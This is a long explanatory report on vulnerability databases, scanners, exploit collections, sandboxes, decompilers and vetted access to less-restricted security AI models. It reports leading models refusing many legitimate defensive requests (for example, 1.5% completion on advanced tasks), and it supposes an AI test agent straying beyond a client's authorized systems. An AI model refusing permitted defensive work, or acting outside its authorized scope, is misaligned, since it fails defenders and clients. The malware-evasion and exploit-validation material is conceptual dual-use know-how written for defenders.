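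After checking all four sources, the administrator knows that the flaw is severe, that attackers use it and which versions have it. They still don't know whether the hospital has an affected device that outsiders can reach, or whether someone has already broken in through it. If an intruder has stolen passwords, installing the fix alone may not keep them out. In 2021, somebody published passwords taken from about 87,000 Fortinet devices, and the company warned that owners who had since installed the fix were still exposed if they hadn't changed their passwords.

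Checking the four sources is a lookup task, so a filtered model with a search tool should do it well. The prediction scores change daily and new records appear all the time, so even an unfiltered model has to look them up.

### More records than anyone can check

Entries for new flaws are often less complete than the Fortinet one, mainly because there are so many. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) gives CISA's count for most of 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives later counts from the security company VulnCheck and the tracking site CVE.ICU.

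| Period | Counted by | CVE records published |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | CVE.ICU | 48,150 |
| January to August 2026 | Zero Day Clock | 57,883 |
| 2026 to 18 September | CISA | more than 67,000 |
| 2026 to 13 November | VulnCheck | 100,222 |
| 2026 to 14 November | CVE.ICU | 97,664 |

The counts differ slightly, but they imply that more than 500 records a day appeared between mid-September and mid-November, about twice the average for January to August. FIRST had predicted 66,000 records for the whole year, but the CVE programme passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). CISA cited a later projection of 96,000 that month, and the programme passed that too in about the middle of November.

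AI seems to be the main cause of the increase. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new records to people using AI tools to search for flaws. The big AI companies' searches account for little of this. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and the rest come from many researchers and companies. Some of the longer-term growth is due to the CVE programme allowing more organizations to issue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, so more flaws get one.

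Some of the new records describe flaws that don't exist. JFrog, a software security company, examined 55 CVEs from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake records still reached the NVD, and one received the maximum severity score of 10, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. AI coding agents are especially exposed to this problem, since an agent told to fix every listed flaw could waste a lot of effort on imaginary ones. The fake records also weaken one argument for using published sources, that they are more trustworthy than a model's output, because AI generated these records.

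NIST has not been able to enrich vulnerability records as fast as they are submitted. NIST (2026) reported that annual submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier. The agency enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. At that rate it would cover less than half of the records published in 2026. A backlog that began building in early 2024 had grown to more than 30,000 records by April 2026.

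On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich, or add details to, every record in its vulnerability database. It now prioritises flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it aims to enrich within a day, as well as flaws in software that federal agencies use or that a presidential order defines as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). Other records still appear in the database, but NIST has no schedule for enriching them. It moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, which it will do "as resources allow".

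NIST also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the submitting organization has already scored. This avoids duplicate work, but the submitter is often the software's maker, which has a reason to prefer a low score. Users can still ask NIST for its own score.

A hospital runs plenty of software that a federal office has never bought, such as an appointment system from a small local company. If a flaw in that system has no severity score or product list, a scanning tool that relies on the NVD may not raise an alert. A filtered model could help by reading the maker's notice, working out which versions have the flaw and comparing them with the hospital's inventory. None of these steps requires knowing how to exploit a flaw.

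The CVE records also vary in quality. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026), a blog post about running vulnerability databases, names slow additions, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common complaints. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the records. It proposes measures such as the share of records that meet set criteria, but no targets or deadlines. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical, partly because the plan doesn't deal with software identifiers. These are the standard names that let a program recognize that a record and an inventory refer to the same product. If the names don't match, the program can miss even a complete record.

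### The 2025 funding scare and the alternatives

All of these sources rely on CVE numbers, and the programme that issues them nearly lost its operator in April 2025. The operator, MITRE, which also runs ATT&CK, revealed that its contract with the US government was about to expire. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reports that the $57.8 million contract was due to end on 16 April and that CISA used an option to extend it for 11 months.

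MITRE and CISA described the episode differently. MITRE said that the government had "identified incremental funding", according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been a "contract administration issue" rather than a funding issue. The programme ran without interruption.

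The CVE programme now looks more secure. In January 2026, its board heard that there would be no funding gap when the extension ran out in March. The new contract reportedly gives the programme a protected place in CISA's budget, although even board members haven't seen the details, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that a planned amendment to the US defence bill would write CISA's role into law.

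The scare encouraged others to prepare substitutes. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs its own vulnerability database. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports that a CVE board member announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over MITRE's work, and that a group in Luxembourg proposed a decentralized way of issuing vulnerability numbers. Zero Day Clock combines CISA's list of known exploited flaws with others from the EU, Luxembourg and VulnCheck.

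Customers who pay for a commercial scanner are better protected. Tenable, which makes a widely used one, says it doesn't depend on the NVD for its scores or checks because it maintains its own database. Tenable has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because large scanner makers have long done their own research. The NVD's retreat therefore probably hurts small organizations that use free tools the most, and these organizations are also the least able to pay for a specialist model.

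### Records and attackers on different clocks

The wait for a complete record can now be indefinite for a flaw that is on no priority list, but some attackers begin exploiting a flaw less than a week after its disclosure. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on research by Google's threat intelligence group, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that was found by an AI agent built by the security firm Hacktron AI. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days.

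Google chose this case as an example, so it is probably faster than usual. Reliable averages are hard to get, partly because the days attackers took are counted from a publication date that may be wrong. MITRE has acknowledged that 87% of its own recent CVE records carry inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027.

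NIST processes known exploited flaws faster, which reduces the problem, but it can do this only after somebody has detected an attack, too late for the first victims. Attackers also don't have to wait for the NVD. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, which shows where the flaw was. A defender who waits for an enriched NVD record may therefore be working from a later source than the attacker. The defender can act sooner on the software maker's notice, which usually comes before the enriched record.

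Most flaws never become urgent. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, and that this share has stayed stable as the total has grown. At that rate, attackers would exploit roughly 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws of 2026. Google's narrower count found 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It is hard for the hospital to tell early on which flaws in its own systems attackers will exploit.

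### What scanners and exploit collections add

Penetration testers use tools that examine the actual systems, which the databases can't do. A vulnerability scanner contacts each machine on a network, identifies the software it runs and compares the versions with a list of known flaws. With a login, the scanner can also read the machine's list of installed programs, which is more accurate. On the hospital's network, a scan might show that a flaw listed in a database affects an old Fortinet firewall that nobody remembered.

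Scanners that rely on version numbers can be wrong. Suppliers of the Linux operating system often repair a flaw without changing the program's version number, so a scanner may report a flaw that has already been fixed. It may also miss a vulnerable component inside another product under a different name. Some scanners send a harmless test request and check how the machine responds. This resolves many of these cases, but only if somebody has written a test for that flaw.

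Exploit collections contain code that takes advantage of known flaws. The Exploit Database is a public archive of such code, much of it written by independent researchers. Metasploit combines a collection of exploits with a testing framework that handles repetitive tasks, such as keeping track of which machines the tester has reached. Its maintainers review each exploit before adding it and rate its reliability, including whether it is likely to crash the target. Many of the exploits include a check that reports whether a system appears vulnerable without breaking into it.

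Atomic Red Team helps the people who watch the network. It is a free library of small tests, arranged by ATT&CK technique, that each imitate one step of an attack. A responder who has written a rule for detecting cleared logs can use a test to clear a log on a spare machine and see whether the alarm goes off. This partly makes up for the catalogue's lack of fresh evidence from the defender's own systems.

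A tester with a filtered model is therefore not at much of a disadvantage when working with known flaws and familiar techniques, because the tools already contain the offensive knowledge. The model can help install them, read their output and write the report. A tester whose model refuses to help can still use the tools but has to do more by hand.

### Flaws that have no entry

Suppose the hospital paid a local firm to build its patient website, and a logged-in patient can see somebody else's test results by changing one number in the page's address. No database lists this flaw, because only the hospital uses this software and CVE numbers are mainly for products that others use too. A scanner may also miss it, because the website returns a valid page as usual. Finding the flaw requires understanding who is supposed to see that page.

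A filtered model might do reasonably well here. If the hospital can provide the source code, the model can check whether the program confirms that the record belongs to the patient, which is mostly a question about the program's logic. Without the source code, a tester has to guess how the website works and where its developers might have taken shortcuts, and knowledge of past attacks helps with those guesses.

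Chains of small weaknesses are even harder to find. The website might reveal staff usernames in an error message, the login page might allow unlimited password guesses, and a shared folder might contain the password to the patient database. Together, these would let an attacker on the public internet reach the patient records, but a scanner could rate the first two as minor and never look inside the folder. The tester has to notice that each weakness helps an attacker exploit the next, and the combination is specific to this hospital. Each entry in a vulnerability database describes one flaw, so even a complete set of entries wouldn't contain the chain.

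Russel Van Tuyl of the security company SpecterOps told Mascellino that the most capable AI models already help researchers find and validate such chains faster. Testers with a filtered model could lose some of that help. If Opus 5's weakness at building exploits is any guide, they might lose less help with planning a chain than with carrying it out.

### Why defenders need proof

The last gap is the lack of proof that a flaw can be reached and exploited in a particular system. The program may never use the faulty part of a vulnerable component, a firewall may block the only route to it, or a setting may disable it. Conversely, a flaw that seems harmless from its description can turn out to be reachable from the public website because somebody changed a setting years ago.

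Proving that a flaw can be exploited can look like attacking, but defenders have several uses for the proof. A scan of a large hospital can report hundreds of flaws, and fixing one of them might mean taking the system that displays X-rays offline for an evening. If a tester shows that an outsider can use that flaw to reach patient data, the hospital has a good reason to accept the disruption. If the tester finds that the route is blocked, the repair may be able to wait until the next scheduled maintenance. Repeating the test after the repair shows whether the flaw was fixed. The test also leaves traces in the logs that a responder can use to write a detection rule.

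Software makers also need proof, because a convincing description can easily be mistaken for a real flaw, as JFrog's case shows. A working demonstration is the clearest way for a maintainer who receives 55 reports to pick out the real one. Demand for demonstrations will probably grow as AI increases the number of reports, real and invented.

A penetration tester can often demonstrate a flaw without causing harm, by showing that it gives access to a harmless file placed there for the purpose and then stopping. This takes the same skill a criminal needs, so AI developers restrict it, and penetration testers face stricter rules than other defenders when they apply for less restricted models.

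A successful test is strong evidence that a flaw is exploitable, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the tester may have lacked the skill or the time. If a model that is poor at building exploits fails to use a flaw, it may report that the flaw isn't exploitable, and the hospital may then put off fixing it. A team with a filtered model should treat failed attempts as no evidence either way.

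### Tested code against a model's memory

The best argument for exploit collections is that their code has been checked more than anything a model produces from memory. A model's code may confuse two versions of a product or include an option that doesn't exist. In a well-maintained collection, other people have run the code against the affected software, corrected its errors and recorded which versions it works on. Testers can read the code before using it and repeat each other's results. For a flaw like the Fortinet one, there is little reason to prefer a model's version, even if the model has no restrictions.

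This argument is convincing for collections like Metasploit that review their contents, but less so for exploit code in general. Anyone can post code and claim that it exploits a recent flaw. Some of it doesn't work, and some contains malware aimed at the security workers who download it. Testers in a hurry are the most likely to need this unreviewed code, because reviewed exploits take time to appear and some flaws never get a reviewed exploit.

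The comparison with a model's memory is also becoming less relevant, because modern AI agents don't have to recall an exploit correctly at the first attempt. They can do some of the checking themselves by writing code, running it on a test system, reading the error and trying again. It is more useful to compare two testers who both have the collection, one with a model that understands exploits and one with a filtered model. The difference between them should be small when the published code works as it is, larger when the code needs adapting to an unusual system, and largest when there is no published code.

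## Sandboxes and reverse-engineering tools

Exploit collections and attack catalogues help with threats that somebody has already studied, but malware analysts often start with a file that nobody has studied. Sandboxes and reverse-engineering tools can still help because they produce new evidence about that file. However, a filtered model might struggle to understand the evidence.

### From a suspicious file to a report

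If the responder finds an unfamiliar program on the accountant's laptop, they first compute its hash and search public databases for it, in case another analyst has already described the file. If there is no match, the responder can submit the file to a sandbox.

Most sandboxes use a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The sandbox starts a clean copy of Windows, copies the file into it and opens it. Monitoring software records which other programs the file starts, which files and registry entries it changes, and which internet addresses it contacts. After a few minutes the sandbox ends the run, compares the recorded activity with its rules for malicious behaviour, and produces a report. It then resets the virtual machine for the next file.

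The monitoring software can run inside the simulated Windows or outside it. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues explain in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) that software on the inside collects more detailed information but is easier for malware to detect. Records from software on the outside are harder to translate into actions such as "opened a document".

Dynamic analysis means running a file to see what it does, while static analysis means examining the file without running it. The simplest static method is to extract readable text, which may include an internet address or an error message. This often fails because many malware authors pack their programs, compressing or scrambling the code so that it unpacks only when it runs. Dynamic analysis gets around packing because the malware has to unpack itself to work, but it reveals only what the malware does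 during that run.

For a closer reading, analysts use a disassembler, such as IDA, which translates the processor's numeric instructions into text. One line of the original program can become a dozen instructions. A decompiler tries to reconstruct something closer to the original program, with recognizable loops and conditions, although the programmer's comments and most of the names are usually lost. Analysts at the security company Bitdefender do most of their work on ordinary programs with a disassembler and decompile when they can, because decompiled code is easier to read.

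Pattern-matching rules save analysts from analyzing the same malware family repeatedly. Once an analyst understands a family, they can write a YARA rule for a distinctive piece of its code or a Sigma rule for the log events it causes. Other people can then recognize the family without knowing how it works. A filtered model can use these rules too, but they help little with a family that no analyst has yet studied.

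### Reading a report

The table shows five lines from an invented sandbox report on the file from the accountant's laptop, with what an analyst might infer from each.

| What the report states | What an analyst might infer | What the inference requires |
|---|---|---|
| The program copied itself to another folder as PrintHelper.exe | It is posing as printer software | Knowing how attackers disguise files, and how real printer software installs itself |
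| It added PrintHelper to a Run key | It will start again at the next login | Knowing how Windows works |
| It listed the other programs running on the machine | It may be checking whether anyone is watching | Knowing attackers' methods |
| It sent 200 bytes to 203.0.113.20 every minute and got no reply | It is contacting an intruder's server and waiting for orders | Knowing attackers' methods |
| It changed no documents | It received no orders during the run, so the lack of damage proves little | Knowing attackers' methods and the limits of sandboxes |

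Every line also has an innocent explanation. Real printer software uses Run keys, and many programs regularly contact a server to check for updates. The combination makes the analyst suspicious, especially a supposed invoice that installs itself as printer software.

A filtered model should be able to interpret the second line, since Microsoft documents Run keys. With the relevant ATT&CK pages in the prompt, it could probably connect the first and fourth lines to known techniques. The last line is the hardest because the model must draw a conclusion from something that didn't happen. A model that hasn't learned that malware may wait for commands might tell the responder that the program is a nuisance but harmless.

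The report also leaves out what the intruder could have ordered the program to do. The analyst would have to read the code to find out. A decompiler might show that the program accepts commands to take a screenshot, copy a file and delete itself. The responder would then know to check whether any of the accountant's files had left the company.

Many sandbox reports include a verdict, a threat score and the ATT&CK techniques that the sandbox's rules matched, so some interpretation and knowledge of attackers is already built into the tool. The rules can be wrong. Maffia and colleagues found that four supposed signs of malware hiding from analysis are also common in legitimate programs.

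### What a short run misses

Sandbox operators have to decide how long to run each file. For *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues submitted a harmless test program to online services, and 32 sandboxes ran it, typically for 30 seconds to 4 minutes. The researchers then ran about 100,000 files, most of them malware, for up to 15 minutes each and recorded which parts of each program's code ran.

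About 98% of the code that ran at all had run within two minutes. Some malware stayed active much longer but mostly repeated itself, as ransomware does when it encrypts one file after another. An operator therefore loses little by stopping the run after two minutes.

Only about 22% to 24% of the malware's code ran in the sandbox. The rest presumably includes functions for situations that never arose there. For example, the banking malware family Blackmoon searched for particular programs to insert its code into and quit when it found none. Running it longer would not have changed this, but installing those programs might have let more of its code run.

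More recent research also suggests that long runs have limited value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The rhythm of execution*, estimated that the chance of learning anything new was 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five. According to a press release from Higher Education Press, *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (2026), the study covered 111,747 malware samples, and the chance was still 5.6% after ten minutes. These odds hardly justify a longer run for a company that processes thousands of files a day, but a responder with one file and an intruder in the network might reasonably let it run longer.

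A single sandbox also shows how malware behaves on only one kind of machine. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyzed an antivirus company's 2018 records of 7.6 million program runs on 5.4 million customer computers. It counted the actions, such as creating a file, in each run of a program, then compared the 75th percentile of those counts with the 25th. The typical gap was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs.

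The Ramnit worm behaves differently on different machines, which can mislead an analyst. On a vulnerable version of Windows 7, if the user has no administrator rights, the worm runs an exploit to gain them and creates many mutexes (markers programs use to coordinate) in the process. On other machines it skips the exploit. An analyst who based a detection rule on those mutexes after a run on Windows 7 would miss the worm on many real computers.

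When Avllazagaj and colleagues grouped runs by similarity, as analysts do to identify malware families, a third of the samples ended up in more than one group. The antivirus company had collected these records only for programs that its first checks hadn't caught, so the malware may have been more variable than average. The remedy is to run each sample on a few machines. On average, file names from runs on three machines were enough to cover 90% of a sample's runs, and more than four runs added little. Running a file on three machines takes no knowledge of attackers, so a small company could have its sandbox do it automatically.

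### Malware that hides from analysis

Some malware checks whether it is running in an analysis system and, if so, behaves harmlessly or stops. Maffia and colleagues tested more than 180,000 Windows programs and found at least one technique for resisting analysis in over 40% of malware samples from 2020, up from about 30% in 2016. Many of these techniques targeted debuggers, which analysts use to step through a program by hand, rather than sandboxes. Checks for virtual machines had become less common, probably because many companies now run their servers on virtual machines and attackers want to infect those.

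These checks may have become more common since then. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that the security company Picus ranked sandbox evasion fourth among the techniques it saw in 2025. According to Fixed Intel, a security news site, Picus found it in about 20% of samples, after two years in which it was not among the company's top techniques. *Malware Trends Report Q4 2025*, from the sandbox company ANY.RUN, lists 51,910 detections of time-based evasion in three months, slightly more than the 46,007 for Run keys and the Windows startup folder.

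Maffia and colleagues also counted tricks against debuggers, so Picus's 20% doesn't mean that evasion has halved since 2020. All of these figures are probably too low, because researchers and companies can count only the evasion they notice.

Evasion makes a sandbox report that shows little activity hard to interpret. If the program from the laptop had exited after two seconds, it might have been harmless, broken, missing a file it needed, or hiding its behavior. A filtered model can learn from one sentence in its prompt that malware sometimes hides, which would at least stop it from declaring the file safe. Working out what in the sandbox triggered the evasion, and what to change before the next run, takes much more expertise.

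### Where analysts use judgement

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional analysts from 18 companies. Most started by running the file or extracting its readable text. They then read the code in depth if those steps didn't reveal the malware's behaviour or they needed more detail.

One analyst said he first runs the file in a virtual machine and checks whether it behaves as he expects. If it doesn't, he tries a physical computer, in case the malware has detected the virtual machine. If that fails too, he unpacks the file and reads it in a disassembler. The tools perform much of the analysis at each stage, but the analyst can't decide whether to go on to the next stage without knowing what the malware should be doing.

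Analysts also have to choose and set up their tools. They found commercial sandboxes easy to use but hard to customize, while open-source ones were flexible but took a lot of effort and technical understanding to set up. Nine of the 21 analysts built their own systems, usually virtual machines with their favourite tools installed. Some adjusted the language, time zone or files to resemble the intended victim's computer. One ran the same file as if from several parts of the world, because he didn't know who the attacker was targeting.

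Even deciding whether to connect the sandbox to the internet can be difficult. Seventeen analysts thought it was useful to let malware reach its real servers, because the traffic between them is often revealing. Two others, from incident response and threat intelligence teams, worried that the attacker would notice. An intruder who learns of an investigation may hide better or speed up, so a responder has to weigh the extra information against that risk. The responder can learn how to turn the connection on from the sandbox's manual, but not whether this intruder is likely to be watching.

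An analyst reading a sandbox report has to separate the malware's activity from everything else Windows was doing at the time. One analyst told Yong Wong and colleagues that a sandbox is useful only to someone who knows how a normal machine behaves, and that ordinary activity by Windows and Adobe software often misleads people. A careful filter would leave this knowledge of ordinary computers in a model's training data, so a filtered model might be quite good at discarding the harmless lines of a report, even if it struggled to explain the rest.

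The interviews rely on analysts' own descriptions of their work, and they date from 2020, so AI may since have taken over some of these steps. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (2024), another interview study led by Yong Wong, still describes analysing evasive malware as a daunting challenge.

### Can models read sandbox reports?

If a sandbox's output could replace knowledge of attacks, a model given the full report should be able to explain what the malware did. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this. Researchers from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike ran five kinds of Windows malware, including ransomware and programs that steal passwords, in CrowdStrike's sandbox. A language model drafted questions about the reports, and security experts checked and edited every question.

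The test has 609 multiple-choice questions, many with several correct options. A model gets credit only if it picks all the correct options and no others, so random guessing scores between about 0.6% and 4%, depending on the strategy. The models scored between 23% and 34%. These figures were corrected in October 2025 after Microsoft staff found an error in the test's code.

The models did little better with the full reports than with versions cut down to the most important fields, so length doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. The shorter versions kept the sandbox's verdict and its ATT&CK labels. Even with the evidence and some of the tool's interpretation, the models got at least two-thirds of the questions wrong.

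The strict scoring makes the models look worse than they were. With nine options, the number Deason and colleagues use in their own calculations, a model that judged each option correctly 88% of the time would get a whole question right about 32% of the time, if its mistakes were independent:

0.88⁹ ≈ 0.32

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because most options are wrong and a model that rejected every one would be right about roughly 74% of them. But a model that scores 32% may still understand much of a report. In real work, an analyst could use a mostly correct explanation if they could spot the mistakes.

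The questions also test background knowledge. One of the paper's sample questions asks which Windows function most strongly suggests that a program is inserting code into another program. Another asks which security measure best stops malware from adding itself to the startup list. A knowledgeable person could answer both without seeing the report. A filtered model would probably do worse on questions like these, and the sandbox's output wouldn't help.

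Deason and colleagues expected reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to do much better than the others, as they do in mathematics and programming, but the improvement was smaller. The researchers suspect that the models had too little training in this kind of analysis. If so, a developer who filters out security text or withholds cyber training could make the problem worse, because the excluded material would include accounts of how experts interpret malware.

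None of the models had been filtered to remove knowledge of attacks, so the test doesn't show how much that knowledge contributed to their performance. Supplying a tool's output was not enough even for these models, which presumably had that knowledge.

The scores are also out of date, because they come from models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers had not yet tested GPT-5 or Claude 4, and newer models have long since surpassed even those. Current models very likely score higher. The experiment by Vasan and colleagues is a better guide to recent ability, and even the newer models in it found only a fraction of the indicators that human analysts had marked.

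A more basic problem for small models is the length of the prompts. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) skipped the malware questions because the full prompts can reach 128,000 tokens and its models had been trained on texts of no more than 8,000. Even the shortened prompts run to about 32,000 tokens. A company that wants to keep its malware reports on its own machines may need a larger model than it expected.

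### Decompilers with built-in AI

Some analysis tools now use a language model to help analysts understand code. A decompiler usually gives functions meaningless names such as "sub_4012A0", and analysts spend a lot of time working out what each function does and renaming it. The model can suggest names and explain the code in plain English.

Often the AI is a general model connected to the decompiler from outside. Gepetto, an add-on for IDA, sends decompiled code to a language model. It started with OpenAI's models and now works with several others, including some that run on the analyst's own computer. GhidraMCP lets a model of the analyst's choice operate Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency.

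A filtered model could be useful in this role because much of the work is programming. For example, it could recognize that a function unscrambles text and name the function accordingly. But if the text turned out to be a list of antivirus products, the model might not realize that the malware was looking for them to shut them down, and would then give the analyst an accurate description of the code that omits its purpose.

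Security companies can partly make up for a model's lack of offensive cyber knowledge by connecting it to their own data. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence (2026) described AI agents that investigate threats with direct access to its threat data. The agents presumably run on Google's own models. Such an agent can check whether an unfamiliar file resembles one that Google has seen before, which helps most with variants of known malware.

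A model connected to a decompiler can still refuse to help. An analyst without vetted access who connects Opus 5 to a decompiler may get no help with compiled programs, which are what decompilers are for, because of the model's filters. Anyone buying an AI decompiler to make up for a filtered or restricted model should first check that it doesn't send the code to the same model.

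## Specialist security models and vetted access

An analyst whose usual model can't or won't explain a decompiled program can try a specialist security model, apply for vetted access to a less restricted one, or ask their employer to run an open-weight general model in-house. A specialist model is supposed to add knowledge, while vetted access only removes restrictions. Running a model in-house gives the employer control over its own data and what the model may do.

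### Small models trained on security text

Makers of specialist models usually take a finished general model and continue its original training on a large amount of text about one subject. This method, called continued pretraining, costs far less than training a new model and preserves most of the original model's general knowledge.

Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B this way. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*) started with Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and collected security text from the web. Cleaning reduced more than 4 terabytes of raw files to about 25 gigabytes, or 5.1 billion tokens. They didn't use FineWeb, the web collection that supplied RedSage's training text, partly because its language filter would have dropped many CVE descriptions, which contain too much code and too many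 abbreviations for the filter to recognize them as English.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Foundation-Sec and three general models got right on four security tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence questions (CTIBench) | 62.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Naming the type of weakness behind a flaw (CTIBench) | 63.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
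| General security questions (CyberMetric) | 84.8 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| Security knowledge and reasoning (SecBench) | 73.5 | 72.3 | 83.2 | 80.0 |

The extra training helped most with naming the type of weakness, where Foundation-Sec slightly outscored a model almost nine times its size. It made no difference on CyberMetric, and the small drop on SecBench was about as large as the normal variation between runs. The score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 61.7% to 59.3%.

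These are mostly lookup tasks, though the weakness test requires a little interpretation. Kassianik and colleagues didn't design the model for programming, so it is a poor choice for building exploits. They also trained it on passages of 4,096 tokens. Even a shortened sandbox report can run to 32,000 tokens, so the model may perform poorly on the evidence malware analysts use.

Trend Micro, another security company, built its Primus models from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B. In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) started with 191 million tokens from trusted sources, about half of them short descriptions of vulnerabilities. They then ran a classifier on FineWeb that flagged 15.3 billion tokens as security text, of which 2.57 billion remained after deduplication. Continued pretraining on the combined collection raised the model's overall score on security tests by 15.88%.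 In a separate step, training a model on worked solutions from OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview raised its score on questions from a professional security exam by 10%.

These results date from early 2025, and the general models in the table are older still. Later specialist models have had more text available to them. For example, RedSage's classifier flagged about six times as many FineWeb documents as Primus's did. But the general models available to defenders have also improved a lot since GPT-4o-mini, so a specialist model that matched it in 2025 isn't necessarily worth using now.

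In 2025, a larger model with good sources already did much better. Google's SecGemini, a reasoning version of its general Gemini Flash model with access to live threat intelligence, scored 86.3% on the threat intelligence questions and 86.1% on the weakness test. Google reported these scores itself, and they don't show how much of the advantage came from the threat data. Still, they suggest that a defender with a capable general model and a good threat intelligence feed has little reason to switch to a small specialist model for factual questions.

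Removing a model's restrictions doesn't add knowledge either. WhiteRabbitNeo is a family of "uncensored" Llama models that its makers tuned for offensive security. Both sizes scored within one percentage point of the original Llama models on all four of Kassianik and colleagues' tests. The tests don't cover exploit writing, where the tuning may have helped more.

Small specialist models are still useful for repetitive work on private data. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single good graphics card. A company could use one to sort thousands of vulnerability records by type overnight without sending its software inventory to anyone. At 72% accuracy, someone would have to check the important records.

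### What OpenAI's cyber models add

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had just divided its vetted-access scheme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the restrictions on some general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development. Red also includes models OpenAI has trained for security, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

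OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and measured how often each completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting past a login. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its normal restrictions and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue access switched off the separate filters around Sol, so the remaining refusals came mainly from the model itself.

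Sol's refusals did not indicate a lack of skill. In a test of building exploits for V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard number of steps. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, which gives the model more information and turns off some protections. But it did worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. The special training seems to have changed the model's willingness much more than its ability.

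OpenAI's announcement quoted an early customer, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't managed after weeks of occasional attempts. He credited both better reasoning and fewer refusals.

OpenAI released a successor on 5 November. The company's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that the researcher sets. Penetration testers need those limits because a client's permission covers only certain systems. If an AI agent testing a hospital's website moves into a supplier's network, the tester could face legal trouble. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI is initially offering the model to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands.

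### Who can get access, and for what

Anthropic reorganized its scheme into three tiers in October 2026. The table compares them with OpenAI's two as they stood in late 2026.

| Tier | Main work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, detection rules, checking flaws and fixes | Organizations and individuals | No stated limit | None stated |
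| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development, advanced vulnerability research | Organizations | No stated limit | None stated |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, detection rules, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
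| Anthropic: Specialized Access | High-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Malware analysts and incident responders are fairly well covered. OpenAI and Anthropic both list this work in their easier tier, and a freelance analyst can apply. The main gap is that OpenAI doesn't relax the restrictions on its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users, who have to choose between a newer model with normal restrictions and an older one with fewer. Anthropic's lowest tier includes recent models from its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet lines.

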